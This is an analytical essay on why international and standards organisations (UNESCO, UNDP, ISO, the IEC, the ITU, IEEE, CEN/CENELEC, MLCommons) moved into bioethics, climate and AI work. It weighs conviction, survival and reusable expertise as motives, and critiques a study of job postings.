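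That approach works only while governments do not feel strongly enough to fight. From 2008 to 2011, UNESCO's experts considered whether to propose a convention against human reproductive cloning. A working group recommended one, reversed its position the next year and reversed it again the year after. Governments could not agree, and UNESCO dropped the idea. *Regulatory Bottlenecks in Global Health* (2023) finds that UNESCO's more recent attempts at new international instruments in bioethics also failed to get past the idea stage, even where the need was clear. Officials had an easier task with the human genome in the 1990s because governments were mostly indifferent rather than divided.

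### Conviction or relevance

Mayor's background is the best evidence of conviction. He was a biochemist reacting to events in his own field, and his worry about patents had nothing to do with UNESCO's finances. The staff also produced three declarations in eight years and then tried to get countries to use them. Nothing in Littoz-Monnet's account suggests that bioethics brought in much money.

But UNESCO also had reason to worry about its relevance. The United States, which provided about a quarter of its budget, left at the end of 1984, and Britain left a year later. Both were founding members, and Mayor took over after they had gone. Littoz-Monnet does not discuss their departure, but the survival explanation requires a threat of this kind, and it came shortly before the expansion. A text on the human genome, written with Nobel laureates, was a good way to show that UNESCO could still do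 something important.

The officials' later behaviour also fits a search for relevance. They did not leave the field to the WHO, the Director-General kept control over the committee, and the staff built support in member states. The committee had so few ethicists that UNESCO might seem to have wanted famous names more than moral expertise, but it could also have chosen members who understood genetics because they had to draft rules for it.

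The theory that governments decide whether a body expands explains this case poorly. Most of UNESCO's members were uninterested, and the United States, formerly its major principal, did not rejoin until 2003. Governments had to approve each declaration, so they could have stopped the work, but they didn't start it.

Conviction is much harder to distinguish from the pursuit of relevance, because Mayor had both motives. He could have wanted to stop the sale of the human genome and also to restore UNESCO's reputation, and he would have set up the same committee for either purpose. Littoz-Monnet's evidence can't separate the two. She interviewed officials in 2014, two decades after the decisions, and people rarely remember having acted for the sake of their organisation's standing. She also assumed, following Downs, that officials act strategically, which is reasonable for studying how they used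 experts to expand but doesn't establish what they wanted.

### The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

By the time UNESCO took up AI, it had much of what it had lacked in 1993. In 1998 it had created a second advisory body, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), for subjects outside bioethics. COMEST published a report on the ethics of robots in 2017. Early in 2019 one of its working groups finished a study of AI that recommended UNESCO draw up a non-binding international text.

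Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister who became Director-General in November 2017, had made the ethics of AI one of her main causes. On the public record, the proposal came from an expert body inside UNESCO, and she took it to the governments on UNESCO's Executive Board. In November 2019, before drafting began, the full membership asked her to prepare the text. Mayor had set up his committee with much less interest from governments.

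UNESCO largely followed the method it had used for bioethics. In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 outside experts to write a first draft, and government representatives negotiated the final version the following year. The text again rests on human rights and human dignity. It calls for human oversight of AI and opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour). All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021.

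UNESCO then took roughly the same approach to AI as it had to national bioethics committees. It designed the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire that governments can use to check whether their laws, institutions and skills are adequate, and a second tool for assessing the effects of a particular AI system. More than 60 countries had begun or completed the readiness assessment by 2025. Donors including Japan and the European Commission have helped pay for this work with earmarked money, but much of that money came after governments had adopted the Recommendation and is weak evidence of why officials proposed it. The shift that Liu found in UNESCO's job postings is too broad to reveal much about AI ethics in particular.

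The portable-assets explanation fits UNESCO's move into AI much better than its move into bioethics. The outside experts Mayor brought in had given UNESCO a tested method for writing ethical texts, which was fairly easy to apply to AI. UNESCO used the method again for a recommendation on neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity), which its members adopted in November 2025. An organisation can evidently enter one field out of conviction or for its reputation, and enter the next because it now has the means.

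Some evidence also supports the survival explanation. The United States stopped paying its dues in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member, and left for a second time at the end of 2018, while the AI study was under way. UNESCO's leaders also had good reason to fear being left out of AI. The International Telecommunication Union had been holding AI summits since 2017, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019. But the timing is weak evidence, because governments everywhere began writing AI strategies in the same years. UNESCO had lost the American money long before then and did not turn to AI until the rest of the world did.

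For a while, UNESCO's AI work seemed to help its relations with the United States, its largest former member. When the Biden administration rejoined in July 2023, American officials argued that staying away let China shape international standards on AI. Two years later the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. Its main objections were to UNESCO's social and cultural causes and to Palestine's membership, not to AI. By then the United States provided only about 8 percent of UNESCO's total budget, because other governments and private donors were giving more. Azoulay, who handed over to Khaled El-Enany of Egypt in November 2025, said she was not planning layoffs. The AI work may have made UNESCO more useful to the United States, but the decision to leave depended on other things.

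### Five leaders of one agency

Mayor and Azoulay both seem to have mattered a great deal, which raises the question of how much depends on who is in charge. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which helps poor countries develop, is a useful comparison because several successive heads faced the same question and answered it differently. Hall's *Moving beyond Mandates* (2024) traces the agency's work on adaptation to climate change, using more than 50 interviews and its board's public records.

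UNDP had no environmental mandate when the UN founded it in 1965. William Draper and then Gus Speth, who led it from 1986 to 1999, moved it towards environmental work, much of it paid for by a new international fund, the Global Environment Facility. Their successor, Mark Malloch-Brown, arrived during a financial crisis and thought UNDP had spread itself too thinly, so he closed its forestry programme, cut environmental posts at headquarters and concentrated on poverty and governance. Kemal Derviş, who took over in 2005, gave no major speech on climate in his first year but had made climate central to UNDP's work by 2007. The former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark took this work further from 2009. UNDP had no adaptation projects in the early 2000s and 193 under way by October 2013.

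Hall concludes that the agency's heads led and that governments on the board mostly endorsed their decisions, including Malloch-Brown's cuts. Those cuts fit the survival explanation poorly, since the agency narrowed its work when it was short of money. But Malloch-Brown let climate projects continue as long as outside funds covered their cost, as resource dependence theory would predict. Derviş and Clark expanded the agency's work when new climate funds were growing quickly. In 2008, Japan alone gave $92.1 million for adaptation in 20 African countries.

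This comparison supports the claim that leaders respond differently to the same opportunities. It is weaker evidence of their motives, because by the time of Derviş and Clark the science, the moral urgency and the money all favoured expansion. Hall also acknowledges that she had no access to records of private meetings between UNDP and governments, and that lower-ranking staff may have influenced the heads.

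### A review of 39 articles

Single cases can't show whether conviction is common. In *What International Bureaucrats (Really) Want*, Ege (2020) reviewed 39 recent journal articles on the staff of international organisations. For each article, he recorded whether it described officials as following the norms of their role or calculating consequences, and whether their goals were those of the whole organisation or something narrower. Combining these two distinctions gives four types of behaviour.

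| How officials decide | Goals of the whole organisation | Narrower goals |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the norms of their profession and role | Responsible: 20 articles | Pathological: 5 articles |
| They calculate consequences | Obedient: 5 articles | Slacking: 9 articles |

Of the 39 articles, 25 portray officials as pursuing collective goals, and about half describe them as responsible. Ege was surprised by how few articles emphasised personal gains such as jobs and promotion. He concludes that researchers should stop assuming self-interest by default.

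That is a fair conclusion about what researchers write, but much weaker evidence of what officials want. An article's findings tend to match its theory. Officials have collective goals in 20 of the 25 articles (80 percent) in which they follow norms, but in only 5 of the 14 (36 percent) in which they calculate. Researchers may choose the theory that suits the organisation they are studying, or they may find what their theory led them to expect. Ege grants that in some of the articles, researchers deduced officials' preferences from theory without observing them.

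The categories also don't match the two explanations at issue here. "Obedient" officials serve the organisation because governments are watching them, not out of conviction. The narrower goals include favouring a powerful state, one's home country or a local interest group, which have little to do with the organisation's survival. Ege counted officials who favour disadvantaged groups as pursuing collective goals if this was in line with the organisation's mandate. The articles also cover many kinds of behaviour, and only some of them deal with why an organisation enters a new field.

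Ege lists Littoz-Monnet's article on UNESCO as an example of self-centred behaviour by a whole bureaucracy, with mission creep as the consequence. A reader who gave more weight to Mayor's fears about patents could have classified the same events as "responsible".

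## Why standards organisations moved into AI

When Federico Mayor wanted UNESCO to work on bioethics, he could appoint a committee and help set its agenda. The head of a standards organisation has less freedom because outside experts write the standards, usually on their employers' time, and member bodies vote on which subjects to take up. Even so, four of the best-known standards organisations started work on AI between 2016 and 2019, and in 2023 an industry consortium that had measured computing speed began to measure AI safety.

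### How a standards organisation gets work and money

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), each country can nominate one body, public or private. New work normally starts with a proposal from one of these members. ISO can create a technical committee only if at least two-thirds of the votes are in favour and at least five members commit to taking an active part. At least 75 percent of the members that vote must approve a finished draft, according to an ISO text reproduced by Certifico, a compliance website. ISO's Secretary-General can therefore promote a subject but can't make the members adopt it.

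In 2024, ISO received 22.6 million Swiss francs from membership fees, 14.9 million from royalties paid by members that sell ISO standards in their own countries, and 7.0 million from its own net sales, according to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*. Almost half of this money depends on sales of standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's sister organisation for electrical and electronic technology, reported operating income of 36.1 million francs for 2025 (IEC, 2026). Nearly half of that also came from royalties and sales, and about a seventh came from schemes that certify equipment against IEC standards.

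Standards organisations have a financial motive to expand, since a new subject gives them new documents to sell. The motive is stronger when a law refers to the document. In the European Union, recognised European bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to comply with EU law, as EUbusiness explains, so few manufacturers want to do without it.

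BusinessEurope (2024), the employers' federation that lobbies in Brussels, quotes a study for the Commission which estimated that about 30 percent of European standards were cited in legislation and that these made up about half of sales. On average, a cited standard therefore earned about 2.3 times as much as an uncited one. Some of that difference may exist because legislators cite standards on subjects that matter to many companies anyway.

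Certification is another source of money, though ISO itself doesn't certify anyone. Auditors charge companies to check whether they follow a standard, and consultants charge to prepare them for the audit. Some of ISO's national members, including BSI and the French body AFNOR, also sell certification. These members vote on new standards, and a standard that auditors can check may give them a new service to sell.

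But a standards organisation can't expand with money alone, because it depends on experts employed by others. The study BusinessEurope quotes counted more than 155,000 experts in European standards work and valued their contribution at €2.5 billion, more than ten times an older estimate of what European bodies earned by selling standards. Industry finances an estimated 93 to 95 percent of the work. If a secretariat chose a subject no company cared about, it would have no experts for the committee. BusinessEurope has an interest in stressing how much its members pay, but secretariats do depend on industry, and this limits which subjects they can take up to raise revenue.

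### ISO's move into management

In its first decades after 1947, ISO mostly wrote specifications for physical things, such as screw threads and shipping containers. In 1979, following a British proposal, it created a committee on quality management, which produced the ISO 9000 standards in 1987. These drew heavily on a British standard, BS 5750, and covered how a company was managed rather than what it made. A company following them had to document its processes, check its work and correct its mistakes in a way that an outside auditor could verify.

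Demand for a shared quality management standard existed before ISO wrote one. Defence ministries and large manufacturers had been auditing their suppliers for years, each by its own rules, and a shared standard let a supplier show many customers the same certificate. It was also very good business, because any organisation in any industry can use such a standard and its certificate has to be renewed every few years. By the end of 2009, organisations worldwide held more than a million certificates to ISO 9001, the standard in the series that auditors use.

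ISO then used the same method for the environment. A group of business leaders approached ISO in 1991, when governments were preparing for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Britain published its own environmental management standard the next year, and the European Community adopted a competing scheme, EMAS, in 1993. ISO set up a committee in 1993 and published ISO 14001 in 1996. Companies had good reason to prefer one international standard to several national ones, and many also preferred a voluntary standard to new regulation.

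ISO 26000, ISO's 2010 guidance on social responsibility, fits the revenue explanation much less well. ISO's consumer policy committee proposed it, and the subject overlapped with the work of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards by treaty. In 2005 ISO signed an agreement with the agency to keep the guidance consistent with those treaties. Business groups did not want another certificate to pay for, and ISO stated in the text that the guidance was unsuitable for certification, giving up the market that had made ISO 9001 so successful. ISO's staff may still have wanted a certifiable standard, but they would have struggled to get one without industry's support.

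### The ITU, from the telegraph to AI

Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 so that clerks would no longer have to copy out messages at each border. In 1885 its members agreed the first international rules for the telephone. The same ministry ran both services in most of these countries, so a separate telephone organisation would have had nearly the same members. Marconi's radio company refused to exchange messages with ships that used its rivals' equipment, and Germany called governments together in 1903 to stop this. They signed a separate radio treaty in 1906 but had the telegraph union's office in Bern handle its paperwork. In 1932 governments merged the two treaties and gave the union its present name, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

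Governments made these decisions and already had an office that knew how to do the work. Internet engineers, by contrast, had their own standards group, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone could join without a government's permission and which published its documents for free. In the 1980s ISO and the ITU backed a rival set of network protocols, which lost to the internet's own. In 1997 the ITU's leadership supported a plan to reorganise the internet's naming system, but the US government preferred a new private body, ICANN, which took over in 1998.

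The dispute peaked in Dubai in 2012, when the ITU's members revised a treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have a larger role in running the internet. The US House of Representatives voted 397–0 against giving the ITU control over the internet, and the ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, denied that the conference was about such control. 89 states signed the new treaty, while 55, including the United States and most of Europe, did not. The ITU's staff may have wanted a role for the organisation, but so did many of its members, and neither group could overcome opposition from the countries where most of the internet's engineers and companies were.

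Five years later, in June 2017, Touré's successor Houlin Zhao held the first AI for Good summit in Geneva with XPRIZE, an American foundation that runs prize competitions. The ITU also set up focus groups, which do preparatory work for standards and are open to non-members. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists one on machine learning in 5G networks and another on AI for health. The 5G group was close to the ITU's usual work and led to a standard in 2019, while the health group was further from that work and was run jointly with the World Health Organization.

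The ITU's members failed to agree on a resolution about AI at their 2018 conference and adopted one only in 2022. They had not ordered a general AI programme, so the ITU's leaders appear to have acted first, after the organisation lost a large part of the communications field to other bodies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the ITU as trying to gain "a stronger footing" in AI standards through its focus groups and summit, but calls the politics of the UN system an obstacle and presents ISO and the IEC as more promising.

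This case supports the relevance part of the survival explanation fairly well, but it is poor evidence for the part about revenue from standards, because the ITU has given most of its standards away since 2007. The summit attracts sponsors, and Switzerland helps to convene it, but its main benefit to the ITU is probably the attention of ministers and technology companies. ITU officials can also point out that AI runs over telecommunications networks and that many poorer countries have a voice at the ITU but no experts on ISO's committees. That would be a good reason to work on AI even if the ITU's protocols had never had a rival.

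### ISO, the IEC and a certificate for AI management

ISO and the IEC have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987. In late 2017, the committee accepted an American proposal to create a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American standards body ANSI ran the subcommittee's secretariat, and the subcommittee's first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. China and the United States both wanted influence over AI standards, and each had more reason to take part once the other did.

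SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate has to set an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, and keep checking and improving its methods. An auditor checks whether the company does these things, not whether a particular AI model is safe. A company can therefore be certified even if one of its models behaves badly, as long as it has a suitable process for finding out and responding.

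The portable-assets explanation fits this standard well. ISO and the IEC use a common template for management standards, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) says this template helps organisations combine several of the standards in one system. A company already certified for information security under ISO/IEC 27001 can extend much of its paperwork to AI. Auditors could also reuse their methods, and in 2025 ISO and the IEC published a further standard on how to audit and certify AI management systems.

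Moving into AI seems to have had little effect on ISO's own income. In 2024, the first full year in which ISO/IEC 42001 was on sale, royalties from members stayed at 14.9 million francs and ISO's net sales rose by about 0.4 million. Even if the AI standard had produced the whole increase, it would have added less than 2 percent to income from sales and royalties. ISO has more than 25,000 standards, so one new title can hardly change the total. Consultants and certifiers, including the national members that sell certification, had more to gain. ISO's leaders may have hoped for more, and one year's results don't show what they expected in 2017.

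The IEC's recent operating losses can't explain its decision to work on AI, because they came long after it. The IEC lost 3.4 million francs in 2025 and slightly more in 2024. But its Secretary-General reported the highest income in its history and attributed record spending largely to investment in digital technology. The IEC also had 39.7 million francs in capital and reserves, about a year's spending. Its leaders clearly do care about relevance, as the Secretary-General also said that new revenue measures were meant to support financial stability and the organisation's "continued relevance".

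### IEEE's standards on ethics

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association of engineers that also writes standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. Its standards arm launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in 2016, without a request from any government and more than a year before ISO and the IEC created SC 42. Staff and volunteers first wrote a long set of principles, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and then proposed standards based on it. The main one, IEEE 7000, appeared in 2021 and sets out a process for identifying the values at stake in a system and turning them into technical requirements.

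IEEE earns most of its money from publications, conferences and membership, so it did not need AI ethics to survive. In 2023 it made its AI ethics standards free, which an organisation mainly interested in selling copies would not have done. Free standards can help to sell certification and training, and IEEE does have a certification programme, CertifAIEd, for which it trains and authorises assessors. The City of Vienna was an early customer. But IEEE entered the field before there was much of a market, so conviction among engineers is a more natural explanation than the need for funds.

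IEEE may also have wanted to start work on AI standards before its rivals. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes IEEE, ISO and the IEC as firmly established in the field. Starting early helps an organisation become established, because later committees tend to borrow terms and methods from existing documents.

### Europe's standards for the AI Act

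Of the standards organisations that moved into AI, the European ones came closest to being ordered to do so. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for developers of high-risk AI systems, for instance on data quality and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, to produce standards on ten subjects by April 2025.

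Yet CEN and CENELEC had started well before that. They set up a focus group on AI in April 2019, according to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its job was to consider Europe's needs and support the work of SC 42. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) dates their creation of a full committee, JTC 21, to June 2021, two months after the proposal. It was clear from the proposal that the Commission would need standards, and the organisations had already prepared for the request by the time it gave the committee a legal purpose and a deadline.

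JTC 21 can adopt texts from SC 42, which should have made its work quicker. But *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* explains that, under ISO and IEC guidelines, committees should not address compliance with particular laws because this could create barriers to trade. The aims also differ, as the AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate European standard on quality management for the Act, prEN 18286, and opened the draft to public comment in October 2025, six months after the original deadline for the full set of standards.

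That month CEN and CENELEC let some of the late drafts skip a final vote, hoping to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules themselves. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the standards and guidelines had to be ready before the high-risk rules applied. After legislators reached a deal in May 2026, ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* gave the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, accordingly gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

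The standards were still late on 6 October 2026, when the Commission proposed to reform the whole system. One of its reasons was that the EU did not yet have its own standards in key technologies such as AI, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026). CEN and CENELEC are not to blame for every delay of this kind. BusinessEurope complains that the Commission presses them to accept unrealistic deadlines, and that in 2021 the Commission's budget for the consultants who check harmonised standards ran out three months early, which created a backlog.

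Writing standards for a law used to help standards organisations sell documents, but it may now reduce their sales. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by two campaigning organisations, that the public must have free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, that the Court wanted standards to be "public, free, and accessible" (hearing highlights, EESC 2026). The October reform would put this into legislation. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports that it would make about 3,650 of roughly 27,000 standards free.

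BusinessEurope quotes an old official estimate that free access would cost national standards bodies 10 to 20 percent of their operating budgets, or €50 million to €100 million across Europe. The estimate assumed these bodies could no longer sell the standards at all, so the loss would be smaller if people could read them online but still had to buy copies to use. International standards pose a further problem because ISO and the IEC own the copyright. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports that copyright restrictions have kept some standards from reaching the Commission.

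CEN and CENELEC did not withdraw from AI after 2024, though they should have lost some enthusiasm if they wanted it mainly for the sales. They may have stayed partly to protect their privileged position in EU law. For now, standards that support EU law come exclusively from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, a third European body that covers telecommunications, according to EUbusiness. But the Commission can write "common specifications" of its own when standards are missing, and companies can then use those instead. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the October proposal would also let the Commission turn to other standards bodies when a need is urgent or highly specialised. If CEN and CENELEC failed to deliver on AI, they would strengthen the case for ending their privilege.

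ETSI also wanted to work on AI and has written its own AI security standards, but the Commission left it out of its 2023 request. BusinessEurope (2024) objected, seeing the omission as part of the "increasing marginalisation of ETSI". BusinessEurope (2026) nevertheless opposes open tenders for standards requests and adding more official European bodies. It also wants a legal basis for paying standards bodies for documents they have to give away. Large companies already know how to work through the existing committees, so this position protects their influence as well as the bodies' income.

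### MLCommons, from speed to safety

MLCommons is a consortium of technology companies and researchers. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests that engineers from companies and universities launched in 2018 to compare how fast computers train and run AI models. The tests let buyers compare chips from competing manufacturers on the same tasks. In October 2023 MLCommons announced a working group on AI safety, which built on research at Stanford University, and in December 2024 it released a safety benchmark called AILuminate.

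AILuminate uses 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. An automated system judges how often a model's responses break the benchmark's rules, and MLCommons grades the model against reference models on a five-step scale. Half the prompts stay secret so that developers can't simply train their models to pass. The subject was new to MLCommons, but the organisation had experience getting competitors to agree on a test and accept the results.

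Members of MLCommons wanted this benchmark as a common way to compare chatbots, and some would benefit from a good grade. No government had requested it, and MLCommons was not short of work, since AI companies kept buying and comparing chips. The main criticism is that companies such as Google and Microsoft help fund the consortium and also make models it might grade, so they have a reason to prefer a test they can pass. The British and American AI institutes were starting to test models at about the same time, but focused more on dangerous capabilities than on the everyday behaviour of chatbots.

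### Who asked, and what the work brought

| Organisation and AI work | Who asked for it | What it brought in | Who else wanted the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE: ethics initiative, 2016 | Its own staff and volunteers | Training and certification; the standards are free | ISO and the IEC |
| ITU: AI for Good, 2017 | Its leadership, with XPRIZE | Sponsors and political attention | ISO, the IEC, UNESCO |
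| ISO and the IEC: SC 42, 2017 | The American member | Little visible growth in ISO's sales; work for certifiers | IEEE, the ITU |
| CEN and CENELEC: focus group in 2019, JTC 21 in 2021 | The organisations first, then the Commission in 2023 | A role in EU law, with doubtful income from sales | ETSI; the Commission itself |
| MLCommons: safety group, 2023 | Researchers and member companies | A new product for its members | AI institutes and other testers |

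The Commission's legal request shows who wanted the work, but CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and can refuse it. If they did, somebody else would write the rules for a large part of Europe's technology industry. They may accept because they agree with the aim, because their members want to influence the result, or because refusal would endanger their place in the system. The survival explanation needs evidence for the third reason, which the request alone doesn't provide.

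The wish to avoid conflicting rules only partly explains why standards organisations moved into AI. They usually give this reason, since a company that sells in many countries would rather follow one standard than ten. Some of their work supports it. Agreements of 1991 and 2016 let the European bodies share work with ISO and the IEC, and CEN and CENELEC's first AI group had the job of supporting SC 42. But it does little to explain why IEEE, the ITU, and ISO and the IEC each began a separate programme within two years. If they had mainly wanted to avoid duplication, at least one of them could have joined another's work. Each had a reason to start its own, because the body that writes the common standard gains influence over the field.

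Government AI institutes could compete with all of these standards organisations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* relays the argument that the institutes' expertise would let them write standards faster than ISO and the IEC, though people might see those standards as less legitimate. The institutes also don't rely on royalties, so they could publish all their standards for free.

Industry influence is separate from the organisation's survival. A company may send engineers to JTC 21 because it wants rules it can accept, and not care whether CEN earns anything from them. Individual experts can also have their own interests. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian member of JTC 21 urged companies, including the writer's own clients, to keep preparing for the AI Act despite the delay. The writer disclosed the committee role, and the advice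 may be sound. But people who help write a standard can also earn money by explaining it, whether or not its publisher makes a profit.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how much such interests matter, because much of the drafting happens in closed meetings. The EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in this work (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Better records of who proposed what would also help distinguish a secretariat's search for relevance from its members' wish to write the rules.

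## Whether staff or governments move first

Few organisations publish a record of who first suggested a new field of work, so Liu tried to work out from job advertisements whether staff or governments moved first. Member governments approve an international organisation's budget and number of posts, but department heads write the job descriptions, and governments rarely take an interest in them. If an organisation starts hiring for a new field before any government funds or requests the work, its staff probably moved first.

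The 630,500 postings came mainly from four recruitment websites, and almost half were for jobs at the United Nations and its development programme, UNDP. Liu read 3,106 postings and sorted them by hand into 27 categories: 25 policy fields from an existing database of mandates, plus AI and administrative support. A language model trained on those examples sorted the rest. A posting that covers agriculture, development and trade counts as a third of a job in each. An organisation's "focus" on a field is the field's average share across all its postings in a quarter of a year. A focus of 18 percent on transport could mean that every new employee spends 18 percent of their time on it, or that 18 percent of new employees work on nothing else.

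### A before-and-after comparison

Liu treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a shock that made AI urgent for everyone at once and that no international organisation had caused. Hiring for digital work might have grown after that date anyway, so comparing hiring before and after the release would not isolate its effect. Liu therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group being studied. For example, if one group's focus on a field rose from 10 to 30 percent while the comparison group's rose from 4 to 9 percent, the estimated effect would be 20 minus 5, or 15 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock. Liu found no significant difference in their trends over the four quarters before the release, although a real difference can be hard to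 detect in noisy data.

The comparison group has 24 bodies whose work is far from AI, such as UNAIDS and the African Union's bureau for animal resources. Liu divided the other organisations by whether their major principal, the member with the largest economy, mentioned AI more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly after ChatGPT's release.

Liu ran the same kind of test on climate change around the negotiation of the Paris Agreement in 2015. Another test used Donald Trump's election in November 2016, when climate change was still a worldwide concern but the American government was about to lose interest in it.

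| Event | Major principal's attitude | Organisations | Estimated change in focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Raised AI | 48 | Telecommunications and AI up 23.7 points |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Did not raise AI | 73 | No significant change |
| Paris talks, 2015 | Raised climate | 43 | Climate up 27.5 points |
| Paris talks, 2015 | Did not raise climate | 30 | No significant change |
| Trump's election, 2016 | United States turned away from climate | 11 development bodies | Climate down 26.1 points |
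| Trump's election, 2016 | United States turned away from climate | All 38 US-led bodies | Climate down 8.6 points, not significant |

The AI effect was stronger where the largest member's economy was far bigger than those of the other leading members. Liu concludes that organisations expand into a field only when their major principal cares about it, and pull back when that principal stops caring.

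### Problems with the AI result

AI can't account for most of the 23.7 points. Even at its peak, it made up less than 0.2 percent of the focus of all postings, which is why Liu combined it with telecommunications, a category that also covers the internet and postal services. Liu argues that governments may respond to AI by regulating telecommunications more broadly. That is possible, but the result then concerns digital work in general, and organisations have many reasons to hire for that.

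All but a handful of the 48 organisations that expanded are European, and most are institutions or agencies of the European Union, for which Liu's rule would make Germany the major principal. The test therefore compares far fewer governments than organisations. EU bodies also had legal reasons to hire. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms came into force. It gave the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities, all among the 48, a role in overseeing the technology companies that banks and insurers rely on. If that law explains some of the hiring, governments moved first. Liu got the same result after removing the European Commission, but that test still included the agencies.

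Some of the classification depends on Liu's judgement. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu counted them as governments that had not made it a priority for international cooperation. Liu's reasons were that Washington preferred decentralised regulation, Beijing accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was mainly interested in redistribution to developing countries. These descriptions are fair, though China's position looks like a reason for UN bodies to expand, and the General Assembly adopted a US-sponsored resolution on AI in March 2024, the month Liu's data collection ended. Because the United States is the largest economy in most worldwide organisations, classifying it this way put the UN, the World Bank and the IMF among the bodies whose principal did not care about AI. If Liu had followed the speeches alone, these bodies would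 have joined the 48, and the contrast between the groups might well have disappeared.

Governments also give these speeches only in September, so the first round after ChatGPT's release was in September 2023, six months before the data end. Much of the hiring that Liu attributes to a major government's priorities happened before that government stated them in a speech. Officials may have guessed correctly what the government would want, as Liu believes, or it may have told them privately.

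The small number of postings is another weakness. The IMF supplied only 1,256 over the whole period, or about 18 a quarter, and all but three of the 48 organisations supplied fewer. A couple of new computing jobs can therefore noticeably change an agency's measured focus. In a version of the test without a comparison group, Liu estimated an immediate rise of 27.8, 21.4 or 10.7 points, depending on which quarters were included. The smallest estimate leaves out the quarter of the release. None of the three is twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance.

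There is another reason to doubt that organisations expand *only* when the major principal cares. The ITU, UNESCO and NATO are all in the group whose principal had not made AI a priority, yet all three had taken up AI before ChatGPT existed. Liu's theory does not easily explain these earlier moves, which include some of the best-known expansions into AI by international organisations, though they don't contradict a result about what changed after November 2022.

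The climate results also have weaknesses. The Paris test has only four comparison bodies. The 2016 result is significant only for the 11 development organisations, and a fall of 26 points is suspiciously large because the World Bank, one of the 11, gave the environment less than 20 percent of its focus on average between 2007 and 2024. Part of the estimated fall may be growth at other organisations, since the estimate is relative to them, and part may be noise.

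The member with the largest economy isn't always the most influential. Liu's rule classifies the Asian Development Bank as US-led, but Liu also describes how Japan has shaped the bank's policies and uses it to promote low-carbon technology. The bank has since branded itself as the region's climate bank, which is easier to understand if its staff were guided by Japan's preferences.

The paper is a draft that has won prizes from the Midwest Political Science Association but has not yet passed peer review. The February 2026 version appears to be the latest, and Liu's website listed it as under review that April. In the check that removes the UN from the data, the graph under the AI heading duplicates the one for climate and the 2016 election.

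### Whether the money came first

The timing of earmarked funding is a more direct test of whether staff or governments moved first. If governments use earmarks to push organisations into new fields, the money should arrive before the organisations hire people to work in them.

Liu matched the postings with a database of 342,812 earmarked contributions, which covered 90 of the organisations, and tested whether more climate money in one year predicted more climate hiring in the next. Liu measured climate money in four ways, as the amount promised, the amount paid, and each of these as a share of the organisation's total contributions. None of them predicted more climate hiring, and on one of the share measures, organisations that received a larger share of climate money hired significantly less for climate the following year. Allowing two or three years for an effect did not change the result.

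This test is better evidence that staff act first than the ChatGPT comparison, because it doesn't depend on interpreting a speech. But governments could still lead by paying through the regular budget, telling an organisation's head what they want, or signalling that money is coming, in which case officials may hire before the contribution appears in any database. The test also covers only climate. Nobody has done the same for AI, so donors could have paid for AI posts in advance.

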